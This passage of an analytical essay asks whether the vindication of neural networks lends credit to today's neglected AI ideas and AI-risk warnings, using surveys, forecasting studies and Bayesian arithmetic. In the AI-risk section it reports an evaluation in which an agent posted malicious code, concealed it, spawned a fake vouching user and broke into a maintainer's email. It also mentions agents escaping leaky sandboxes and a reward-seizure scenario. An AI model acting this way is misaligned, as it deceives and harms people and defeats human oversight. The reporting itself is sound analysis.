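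As with neural networks before 2012, though, "kept down" has to mean disfavoured, not suppressed. Marcus himself reported in 2022 that large groups at IBM, Intel, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had begun to invest seriously in neurosymbolic methods. Belle and Marcus mention workshops and a new journal. They also say that AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in the spirit of the approach.

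The claim of vindication depends on a very broad definition of "neurosymbolic". Marcus cites the researcher François Chollet, who says that joining a language model to a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus are more careful and concede in a footnote that people dispute whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. Hinton had objected to "people putting programs inside", but when a language model uses a code interpreter, the network writes the programs and people supply the interpreter.

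In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and eight need 255. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple had reasoning models attempt the puzzle without using code, and the models failed at around eight discs. Another group then let models write code and got much better results. Marcus takes this as proof that networks need symbols. But a network had written a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs, which is the general solution he had said networks couldn't reach.

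A robot system from Tufts University comes closer to what Marcus has advocated, because people built a symbolic planner into it. He reports that it succeeded 95 per cent of the time on a three-block version of the puzzle, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural rival. On a four-block version that was new to it, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and the neural systems never finished. It also used far less energy. The margins are impressive, but the puzzle has fixed rules, which should favour a planner, and Marcus acknowledges that the system was purpose-built.

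### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He still believes in neural networks but rejects the idea that networks trained to predict text will reach human-level intelligence. His reasons are more specific than the charge that everyone is following a fashion.

They start from a difference between predicting text and predicting video. A language model can't determine which word comes next, but it can give a probability to each word in a finite list. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A network that tries to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details that the earlier frames don't determine, such as the movement of individual leaves. LeCun's alternative trains two parts together. An encoder turns the video into a simpler description that leaves out what can't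 be predicted, and a predictor works out how that description will change. The main difficulty is that the encoder can produce the same description for everything, which makes prediction trivially easy and useless.

LeCun hopes to use this to build a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A machine with a good world model could plan by trying out actions in it until it found a sequence that reached its goal. He argues that language models lack this ability, and that training them on experts' answers can't make up for it because there will always be questions the experts didn't cover.

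He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping this would teach a machine how the world works, and he admits he was surprised that the same basic method succeeded mainly with text.

Another of his arguments has fared badly. In a New York Times profile from January 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*, he argues that language models' mistakes pile up as tasks get longer. If a model has a chance *e* of making an error at each step and can't recover, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that falls to a half after 69 steps. To have the same chance of completing a task 27 times as long, the model would need an error rate of about 0.04 per cent.

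METR's time horizons grew by roughly that factor in twenty months, though on different sets of tasks. Either the models now make far fewer mistakes or they catch and repair them. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, favors the second explanation in the same profile, saying that a system can try many options before settling on an answer. LeCun could reply that such a system is no longer a pure language model, which brings back the dispute about definitions.

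### Who draws the parallel

Journalists, in their own words rather than his, have drawn the parallel with neural networks more forcefully than LeCun has. A 2025 Wall Street Journal headline reads, "He’s Been Right About AI for 40 Years. Now He Thinks Everyone Is Wrong." The New York Times profile says he took up neural networks when "most researchers thought the idea was hopeless", and *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's interview for the Financial Times, describes the field he entered as practically dead and taboo.

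LeCun sometimes makes the comparison himself, most plainly to Mitchell in March 2026, when he likened the fixation on language models to the habits of mind that had kept people from neural networks. He also told Heikkilä that he is "pretty good at guessing what type of technology will work", which invites people to trust his record. He told Manyika that a good idea can take thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did, but he said this to explain why scientists should publish.

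LeCun also told an audience in April that human-level AI is almost certainly harder than people think, because for seventy years it always has been, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). This is a better argument than the parallel with the neglect of neural networks, since it rests on many failed approaches rather than one that succeeded, but it counts just as much against world models.

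His complaint about a "herd" is different again, because it offers an explanation for why the companies agree. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report of his appearance at VivaTech in 2026, he says that the laboratories hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying something else. If so, ten companies betting on language models provide much less evidence than ten independent judgements would, though this doesn't make the alternative any more likely to work.

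### Money and a fair test

Supporters of scaling can answer that nobody is shutting LeCun out now. As a student in France, he couldn't find a supervisor who worked on neural networks. He told Mitchell he settled for a professor from outside the field, who said LeCun looked smart enough and agreed to sign the papers. *Yann LeCun's raises $1 billion in bet against LLMs* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that his new company has raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Before that, he worked on world models at Meta for years, with Mark Zuckerberg's support until the company's priorities changed in 2025.

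A billion dollars is far less than the hundreds of billions going into language models, but it is about what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the year before GPT-3. If world models are as promising now as language models were then, a billion dollars should be enough to produce results that people notice.

LeCun's own memories suggest that the industry would respond to a better method. He told Manyika that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every phone was using it. Companies that followed one another into language models could presumably abandon them the same way, but so far they have had little reason to. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University agrees with LeCun that today's technology is no path to true intelligence, but points out in the New York Times profile that LeCun's newer methods are unproven.

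### One story, several heroes

At least three groups can therefore use the same argument: supporters of hybrids, of world models and of scaling. Each can also claim to be the outsider. Marcus and LeCun are outnumbered in the companies that build language models, but most of the researchers in the AAAI survey shared their doubts about scaling. A supporter of scaling who reads that survey can feel as embattled as Sutskever did in 2010.

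The three conclusions conflict. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and that Sutton thinks adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Marcus complains that LeCun attacked him for years before adopting much the same criticisms of language models. If past neglect were a reason to believe one of the three, it would be an equally good reason to believe the others, and they can't all be right. Choosing between them requires evidence about the points on which they disagree.

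LeCun has at least given dates for some of his predictions. In spring 2025 he said there was "absolutely no way" that scaling language models would produce human-level AI within two years. That October he told an audience at MIT that within three to five years world models would be the dominant design and nobody in their right mind would use language models of the present type. The first forecast can be checked in spring 2027 and the second between 2028 and 2030.

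## 2023–2026: the pioneers as witnesses for and against AI risk

In 2023 two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for neural networks changed sides on AI risk. In March Bengio signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a series of television warnings that started the same month, and he left Google that spring. In May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) counts over 350 experts and public figures among the signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

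A year later Hinton and Bengio published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Their co-authors included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the former student whose worries about extinction had baffled his labmates in Montreal.

Until then, an AI risk advocate who cited the history of neural networks had to explain why its pioneers weren't worried. Now the advocate could say that the warning came from people who had been right about neural networks when most experts were wrong.

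### Their reasons

Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. In interviews that spring he gave two reasons for changing his mind. Language models could already do more than he had expected, and he had come to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains. Copies of one network can learn from different data and then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, so they have to explain things in sentences, which is very slow.

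That argument concerns how capable machines might become. Hinton again explained why he thinks such machines are dangerous in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures, a public series he hosts in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things. He compared a person supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

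Bostrom and Russell had made the point about goals years earlier. Hinton added an informed opinion about how soon it would matter. That question is closer to his expertise, although by his own account he had been wrong about that too. His point about nature is weaker than it sounds, because no animal designed its more intelligent successor, while people do choose how to train AI. Hinton answers that present methods don't give them enough control. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model that produces answers people like may still not have the goals the companies intended.

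Bengio also came to expect human-level AI sooner. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that it might arrive within a few years or decades, though he had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away. In essays that year he warned that a machine trained to maximise a reward might learn to get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself, which would give it a reason to stop anyone from taking that control back. He also warned that someone might build a dangerous machine on purpose. He thought he had been slow to recognise the risk partly for psychological reasons, since people who feel good about their work resist the idea that it could do great harm. Krueger had guessed much the same about the pioneers, and he seems to have been right about Bengio.

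A reader who had never heard of the two men could assess these reasons just as well.

### Two out of three

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, under the heading *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, they reply that of the three Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio are outspoken about the danger and LeCun is outspokenly dismissive. They add that Hinton personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50 per cent.

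Other sources give a lower figure for Hinton. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio at 20 per cent and LeCun at less than 0.01 per cent. Hinton has explained that the higher number is his own impression and the lower one takes into account the opinions of other people he knows. So he doesn't think his record entitles him to ignore colleagues who disagree, and quoting only the higher number omits his adjustment for their views.

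Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to defer to Hinton either. They recommend looking at the arguments on both sides and treating explanations of why experts disagree as an afterthought. They think experts disagree because the field is immature, but that this doesn't mean danger is far off, as it usually would. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, but AI companies train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work inside. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by the lack of consensus. It does little to show that extinction is nearly certain, and they say themselves that disagreement doesn't establish the book's thesis.

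Coverage of the 2026 lectures relied more on the speakers' standing. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) introduces Hinton as a Nobel laureate. He received the prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. In *Driverless*, the Canadian journalist Paul Wells (2026) wrote that he had been reading distractedly about AI's risks until two of the world's top experts "made it feel more real and urgent".

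The other expert was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told the audience that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things and nobody could stop them. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported Christiano's estimate for the next twelve months in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

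Christiano also offered evidence of a kind nobody had in 2015. In a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is an example of a machine treating human oversight as an obstacle, as Russell had predicted. One case can't show that a takeover is likely within three years, but it bears on the question far more directly than the speakers' credentials do.

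Hinton said in Toronto that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. By his present view, he and most of the field were wrong about this for decades, which complicates the use of his record in debates about AI risk.

### LeCun's dissent

LeCun has the same record as the pioneers who warn about AI risk, but he rejects their conclusion. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When Forlini asked about a series of incidents that year, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, LeCun called them "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to, and the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted programs)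 were "leaky and horribly designed".

This diagnosis may well be right, but it fits awkwardly with LeCun's earlier confidence that competent engineers wouldn't leave out obvious safeguards. By his own account, engineers at a leading company have now left holes in an obvious safeguard. Russell was worried about this kind of case, in which a machine does exactly what someone asked by means nobody wanted. LeCun can still reply that these machines were weak, the damage was limited and companies will learn from it.

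He gave more of his reasons in Seoul that October, according to a Korean report by Park Ji-eun (2026) for iNews24. He said that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many areas. With proper standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

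The first reason has the same weakness as the reassurances of 2015, since it could stop being true as the machines improve, and he already has to make an exception for two fields. Gradual progress is a better reason for optimism because it would give people time to correct mistakes, though a steady trend can still be very fast and leave them little time. The comparison with jets shows the main disagreement. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, a method that works as long as the early failures are survivable. LeCun thinks AI's early failures will be survivable, while Hinton and Bengio fear that one of them might not be.

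LeCun doesn't think well of the systems the companies now sell, either. According to the description of his May 2026 interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he believes language models are "intrinsically unsafe". That is hard to reconcile with his remark in Seoul about adjusting them, unless he means that they are unreliable but too limited to take over. DT Next reports that he has also argued that freely shared AI is the safest kind, because no single company controls it and anyone can use it to find and fight risks.

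Much of what he told Forlini was about motives. He said that people in AI safety usually have "an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded". None of this addresses Hinton's argument, which doesn't depend on effective altruism.

If being right about neural networks made someone a reliable judge of AI risk, LeCun would be as reliable as Hinton and Bengio, and they can't all be right. The two-to-one majority is very weak evidence because their opinions aren't independent. The three men worked closely together for decades, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same language models.

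### Does one bold success predict another?

The three pioneers disagree, and having been right against the consensus can be evidence of poor rather than good judgement in general. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) found this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, which combined a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and real forecasts from The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

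Every six months the newspaper asked about 50 leading economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Fang explained on Freakonomics that she and Denrell checked seven consecutive surveys to see whether people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes were also good at predicting ordinary ones. On average, they were worse at it than the others. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed by an average of 41.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the other forecasters.

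For example, suppose the quantity to predict follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it usually falls within a point or two of 0. Each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true value plus an error of the same typical size. Half the variation in the clue is error, so the best forecast is half the clue. A careful forecaster gives that forecast, while a bold one gives the full value of the clue.

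| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, all cases | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error when the true value is 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Chance of predicting 3 or more when the true value is 3 | about 0.1% | 50% |

The bold forecaster is twice as bad overall but looks prescient whenever something extreme happens. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) got a similar result with a deliberately bad forecast. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, they added 2.5 to the best possible forecast every time, which raised its average error from 0.64 to 2.51. Yet on the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the altered forecast had an error of 1.16, against 1.35 for the original.

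A hostile reviewer on the blog Daily Speculations objected that Denrell and Fang's data covered only three years, from 2002 to 2005, and that their result followed partly from how they defined an extreme outcome, as one more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. Someone who often makes forecasts that far from the average will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and also make larger errors. That is true, but Denrell and Fang were making roughly the same point, that correctly predicting extreme outcomes is mostly a sign of boldness.

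A later study by Deaves, Lei and Schröder, *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, is less open to the objection and has much more data. They examined over 20,000 forecasts of the German stock market made between 2003 and 2010. Forecasters whose predictions varied most had larger errors. The researchers then dropped the 70 per cent of forecasters whose predictions had varied most over the previous year, regardless of their accuracy. The average forecast of the rest beat a naive guess by 4.4 per cent, measured by squared error, compared with 1.1 per cent for the whole group.

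In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who foresaw a hugely successful technology. If that is right, Hinton's success with neural networks would be no reason to trust him about AI risk and might even be a reason for caution. But the field data concern economic figures a few months ahead, where luck matters a great deal. Denrell himself distinguishes such tasks from ones like sprinting, in which nobody wins by chance. Research lies somewhere between the two. Hinton spent decades making neural networks work, learned a great deal about them, and helped bring about the outcome he had predicted.

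Another difference is that Hinton and Bengio reached their present view by changing their minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked about 80,000 political predictions by nearly 300 experts, told Freakonomics that poor predictors are dogmatic, meaning they are unwilling to revise their opinions in good time when new evidence comes in. By that standard, Hinton and Bengio's reversal in 2023 counts more in their favour than their persistence in the 1990s does. They had spent their lives on neural networks, so the conclusion was unwelcome, and wishful thinking is unlikely to explain it. LeCun's consistency isn't necessarily dogmatism, though, since he may think the new evidence is weak.

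### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made another bold forecast after his success with ImageNet. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The longer deadline passed in late 2026, and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

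That defence is partly fair. By 2025 programs could match specialists at detecting some conditions, and hospitals used them widely. But most looked for one thing at a time and often did worse on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. Radiologists also spend much of their day on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. And "stop training radiologists" was advice about jobs, which would have made the shortage worse if anyone had followed it.

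A miss after a famous hit is what Denrell and Fang's work would predict, but this one deserves limited weight. Nearly every forecaster has misses, and Hinton has also erred in the other direction, when he put superintelligence 30 to 50 years off. His mistake is more useful as an example of a forecast that depended on two kinds of knowledge. He knew a lot about what networks could learn to see in a picture but much less about how hospitals work. Forecasts of an AI takeover likewise depend on what companies and governments do as well as on what networks can learn, and so does LeCun's confident prediction that engineers will build adequate safeguards.

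### A divided field

The argument from neglect also applies only if most researchers in the field reject the warning, as most machine learning researchers rejected neural networks around 2000. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

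*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to one version of a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Overall, 68.3 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority.

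Most of the people invited didn't reply, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely to. The answers are better evidence of what researchers think than of how likely extinction is. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Those respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That estimate already looks too long, since Constantin reports that by November 2026 Christiano was citing hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

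Opinion was divided even before Bostrom's book appeared. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported surveys of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents gave about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Some of the groups had a special interest in the subject, so this probably overstates the worry in the field at large. Krueger's experience in Montreal suggests that someone could work in a leading laboratory at the time and hardly encounter this worry.

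A newer and smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Advocates can take this to mean that some experts still dismiss the risk because they haven't heard the arguments, as Krueger suspected of his colleagues. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

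By 2026 some people at the top of the industry shared the worry. Christiano, who sits on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed in September that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called such scenarios absurd but accepted that Coxon was in a position to report what many people at the companies thought.

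Whether mainstream researchers still dismiss AI risk therefore depends on the claim. Few now dismiss the view that AI might cause a catastrophe and that someone should work on preventing it. Judging by a median of 5 per cent, most do reject Yudkowsky's view that extinction is nearly certain on the present course. His claim at least resembles neural networks in the 1990s in that most researchers are sceptical of it, but the milder claim has far too many eminent supporters for the comparison to work. LeCun is now the dissenter among the three Turing Award winners, and he could cite the history of neural networks in support of his own view that there is nothing to fear.

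## What one vindicated idea shows about other neglected ideas

Rival camps can all cite the history of neural networks, so it doesn't show which unpopular idea is true, but it could still make each of them a little more likely. How much more likely depends on how often experts dismiss correct ideas and how often they dismiss wrong ones, and people who tell the story usually leave out the dismissed ideas that were wrong.

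### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to follow with counts. Imagine 1,000 new ideas, of which 5 per cent (the base rate) are correct. That gives 50 correct ideas and 950 wrong ones. Suppose experts dismiss 20 per cent of the correct ideas and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they describe experts who are good at their work and sometimes miss things. They dismiss 10 correct ideas and 855 wrong ones, so a dismissed idea has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being correct (10 in 865). Of the 135 ideas they don't dismiss, 40 are correct, or about 30 per cent.

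Now suppose the history of neural networks persuades someone that experts are much worse at spotting correct ideas and dismiss 60 per cent of them. The experts then dismiss 30 correct ideas along with the same 855 wrong ones, so the chance that a dismissed idea is correct nearly triples, to 30 in 885, or about 3.4 per cent. That is still below the 5 per cent chance it had before anyone knew what the experts thought, so their dismissal still counts against it.

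The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that an idea is correct start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and the experts' verdict multiplies them:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{dismissed})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{dismissed})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{dismissed}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{dismissed}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the idea is correct than if it is wrong. If the ratio is below 1, dismissal makes the idea less likely to be correct. If it is exactly 1, dismissal makes no difference, which is what Gwern claims about AI researchers' reassurances. Dismissal counts in an idea's favour only if the ratio is above 1, which means that experts dismiss correct ideas more often than wrong ones.

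| Share of correct ideas that experts dismiss | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a dismissed idea is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 100% | 1.11 | 5.5% |

The experts in the bottom row dismiss every correct idea, but they also dismiss nine in ten wrong ones, so their dismissal barely raises the chance that an idea is correct. With these figures, even the worst possible record of missed discoveries would not make a dismissed idea likely to be correct.

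Dismissal would count in an idea's favour if a field dismissed correct ideas more often than wrong ones. If experts dismissed 60 per cent of correct ideas and only 30 per cent of wrong ones, for example, the ratio would be 2 and a dismissed idea would have about a 9.5 per cent chance of being correct. Anyone who treats dismissal as a point in an idea's favour therefore has to show that the field has this bias. The neglect of neural networks doesn't show it, because it is a case of experts missing a correct idea and contains no information about how they treat wrong ones.

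### How far one case should move the estimate

The jump from 20 per cent to 60 was larger than one case justifies. An estimate of 20 per cent is presumably based on some experience, and the more experience there is, the less one more case should change the estimate. Suppose the experience is equivalent to ten correct ideas, two of which experts dismissed. Neural networks add an eleventh correct idea and a third dismissal. The new estimate is 3/11, or 27 per cent, and the chance that a dismissed idea is correct rises from 1.2 per cent to about 1.6.

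Neural networks fell out of favour twice, so a supporter might want to count them twice. That gives 4/12, or a third, and a final chance of 1.9 per cent. Raising the estimate to 60 per cent would take ten further dismissed ideas that turned out to be correct, and raising it to 90 per cent, where dismissal stops counting against an idea, would take seventy in a row.

Giving the starting estimate the weight of ten cases may be too confident for someone who knows little about the history of science. If it is worth only one case, one more dismissal raises it from 20 per cent to 60. This is probably why the story impresses people who are new to the subject. They should become harder to sway as they learn more, because machine learning has plenty of good ideas that experts accepted quickly. Support vector machines became popular because they worked. Backpropagation revived neural networks within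 a few years of 1986. Even the GPT-3 paper soon won a best paper award.

### The cases people remember

People mostly remember and repeat cases in which the experts were wrong, and rarely cases like support vector machines, which experts welcomed. This selection effect makes expert error seem more common than it is.

A field's history can be almost certain to include a vindicated outcast even if its experts rarely dismiss correct ideas. Suppose the history contains 100 correct ideas, and experts independently dismissed each with a probability of only 5 per cent. The chance that they dismissed at least one is 99.4 per cent. If they dismissed half of all correct ideas, the chance would be practically 100 per cent. Finding such a story after looking for one is therefore almost no evidence about whether a field's experts dismiss correct ideas rarely or often.

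The argument from neural networks can be partly defended against the charge of cherry-picking. People who use it didn't have to search all of science for a neglected idea that was later vindicated, because neural networks are the most important idea in AI, the field they are arguing about. Someone who chooses the case for that importance can fairly count it as one full case, but only one.

On the other hand, counting only experts' known mistakes can understate how often they dismiss correct ideas. If everyone gives up on an idea after experts dismiss it, nobody finds out that the experts were wrong. Even LeCun left neural networks for about five years. Some ideas remembered as failures may have been good ones with less stubborn supporters.

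Citation records give some sense of how often recognition comes late. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) scored 22 million papers by how long each went with few citations and how sharply its citations then rose. The vast majority scored low, but the scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between ordinary and extreme papers. Some papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. Late recognition is less unusual than earlier studies had suggested.

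The chance of a revival also falls steeply the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, according to an earlier study by van Raan, which he summarises in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). The length of the wait matters less for papers that kept attracting a little attention. Neural networks were more like these, since Hinton had papers at NIPS throughout the years of neglect. An idea that nearly everyone has ignored for decades has a worse chance of revival than neural networks ever had.

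The crudest version of the argument is called the Galileo gambit. *You're probably not Galileo*, by Browne and Kavanagh, defines it as offering mockery of a theory, or a consensus against it, as a reason to take the theory seriously even without meaningful evidence for it. Their example is Heather Heying, who likened her and her husband's theories about Covid-19 to the work of Galileo and Pasteur. Heying conceded that for every Pasteur there must be thousands of people whose ideas didn't work out. This low base rate of success is the main problem with the argument. If experts mocked those thousands as well as Pasteur, their mockery doesn't help anyone tell whose ideas will work out.

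Few people in the AI debates go this far. Marcus, LeCun, Hinton and Russell all give technical reasons for their views. People cite the past neglect of neural networks to support the rest of their case when their technical reasons run out.

### Checking a list of mavericks

People also tend to exaggerate stories of vindicated outcasts when they retell them. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whom their colleagues had supposedly ridiculed. The list is roughly alphabetical, so the first ten shouldn't be especially weak examples.

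Two of the examples held up. For decades, geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for saying that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington, and physicists and astronomers neglected Hannes Alfvén's ideas about plasma for about thirty years. Alexander gave half a point each to Chandrasekhar, whose early work on black holes Arthur Eddington attacked, and to Chladni, who argued that meteorites were real. Chandrasekhar had the quiet support of Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli, and Chladni won most people over within about ten years.

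The other six scored nothing. According to the list, chemists thought Svante Arrhenius's theory of charged atoms was crazy. His examiners were unimpressed, but Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the best chemists of the time, travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. Robert Bakker, the supposed lone champion of warm-blooded dinosaurs, had learned the theory from his professor at Yale. Even according to the list, nobody ridiculed Watson and Crick.

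That makes three out of ten. Alexander guesses that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. By his standard, neural networks would probably get half a point. Most researchers scorned them for a decade or more, but their supporters kept good jobs, published at the leading conferences and formed a small movement with its own funding.

Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, and for some of them Alexander relied on short online biographies. He also admits that his faith in consensus is hard to refute, because he counts it as a success when a field corrects a mistake, and as the start of a correction when only the field's leading specialists disagree with the accepted view. But the check shows that such lists are weak evidence. Even if all ten entries had been accurate, the list would leave out every correct idea that experts accepted and every wrong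 one that they dismissed, and nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio without those.

### What editors and reviewers miss

A better estimate would start with everything the experts judged, including what they rejected. Journals and conferences sometimes keep such records, which are the closest available to a fair count. But the records cover single papers instead of whole ideas, and success is measured by citations, which isn't the same as being right.

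Kyle Siler, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), they rejected all 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

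Supporters of neglected ideas like to quote this half of the study, but the other half shows that the editors and reviewers did well on average. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the 62 papers they accepted were cited more often than the 757 that other journals later published. Manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations, whether or not the journals accepted them. Those that editors rejected at once were cited less than those they sent out for review.

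The 14 rejections are less damning than they sound, because the journals rejected nearly everything. If the editors had picked their 62 papers at random from the 800 or so that eventually appeared somewhere, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. So the real editors did no better than chance with the top 14, but the result can't show that they did worse. A rejection would have been a good sign only if they had done worse. Some of the rejections may not have been mistakes, since a paper can suit a specialist journal better.

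Both halves could have the same cause. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary of the study for journal editors, notes that selection methods that raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. An editor who rejects anything unusual will reject many bad papers and occasionally an excellent one.

Other journals' records show a similar pattern on average. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by *JASSS*, a journal of social simulation, averaged 13.7 citations when published elsewhere, against 34.4 for the papers *JASSS* accepted. For *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers where they had submitted 10,580 ecology papers before publication. Papers that became highly cited were 23 per cent as likely as ordinary ones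 to have been rejected before review, and 41 per cent as likely to have been rejected after it. These figures are very close to likelihood ratios.

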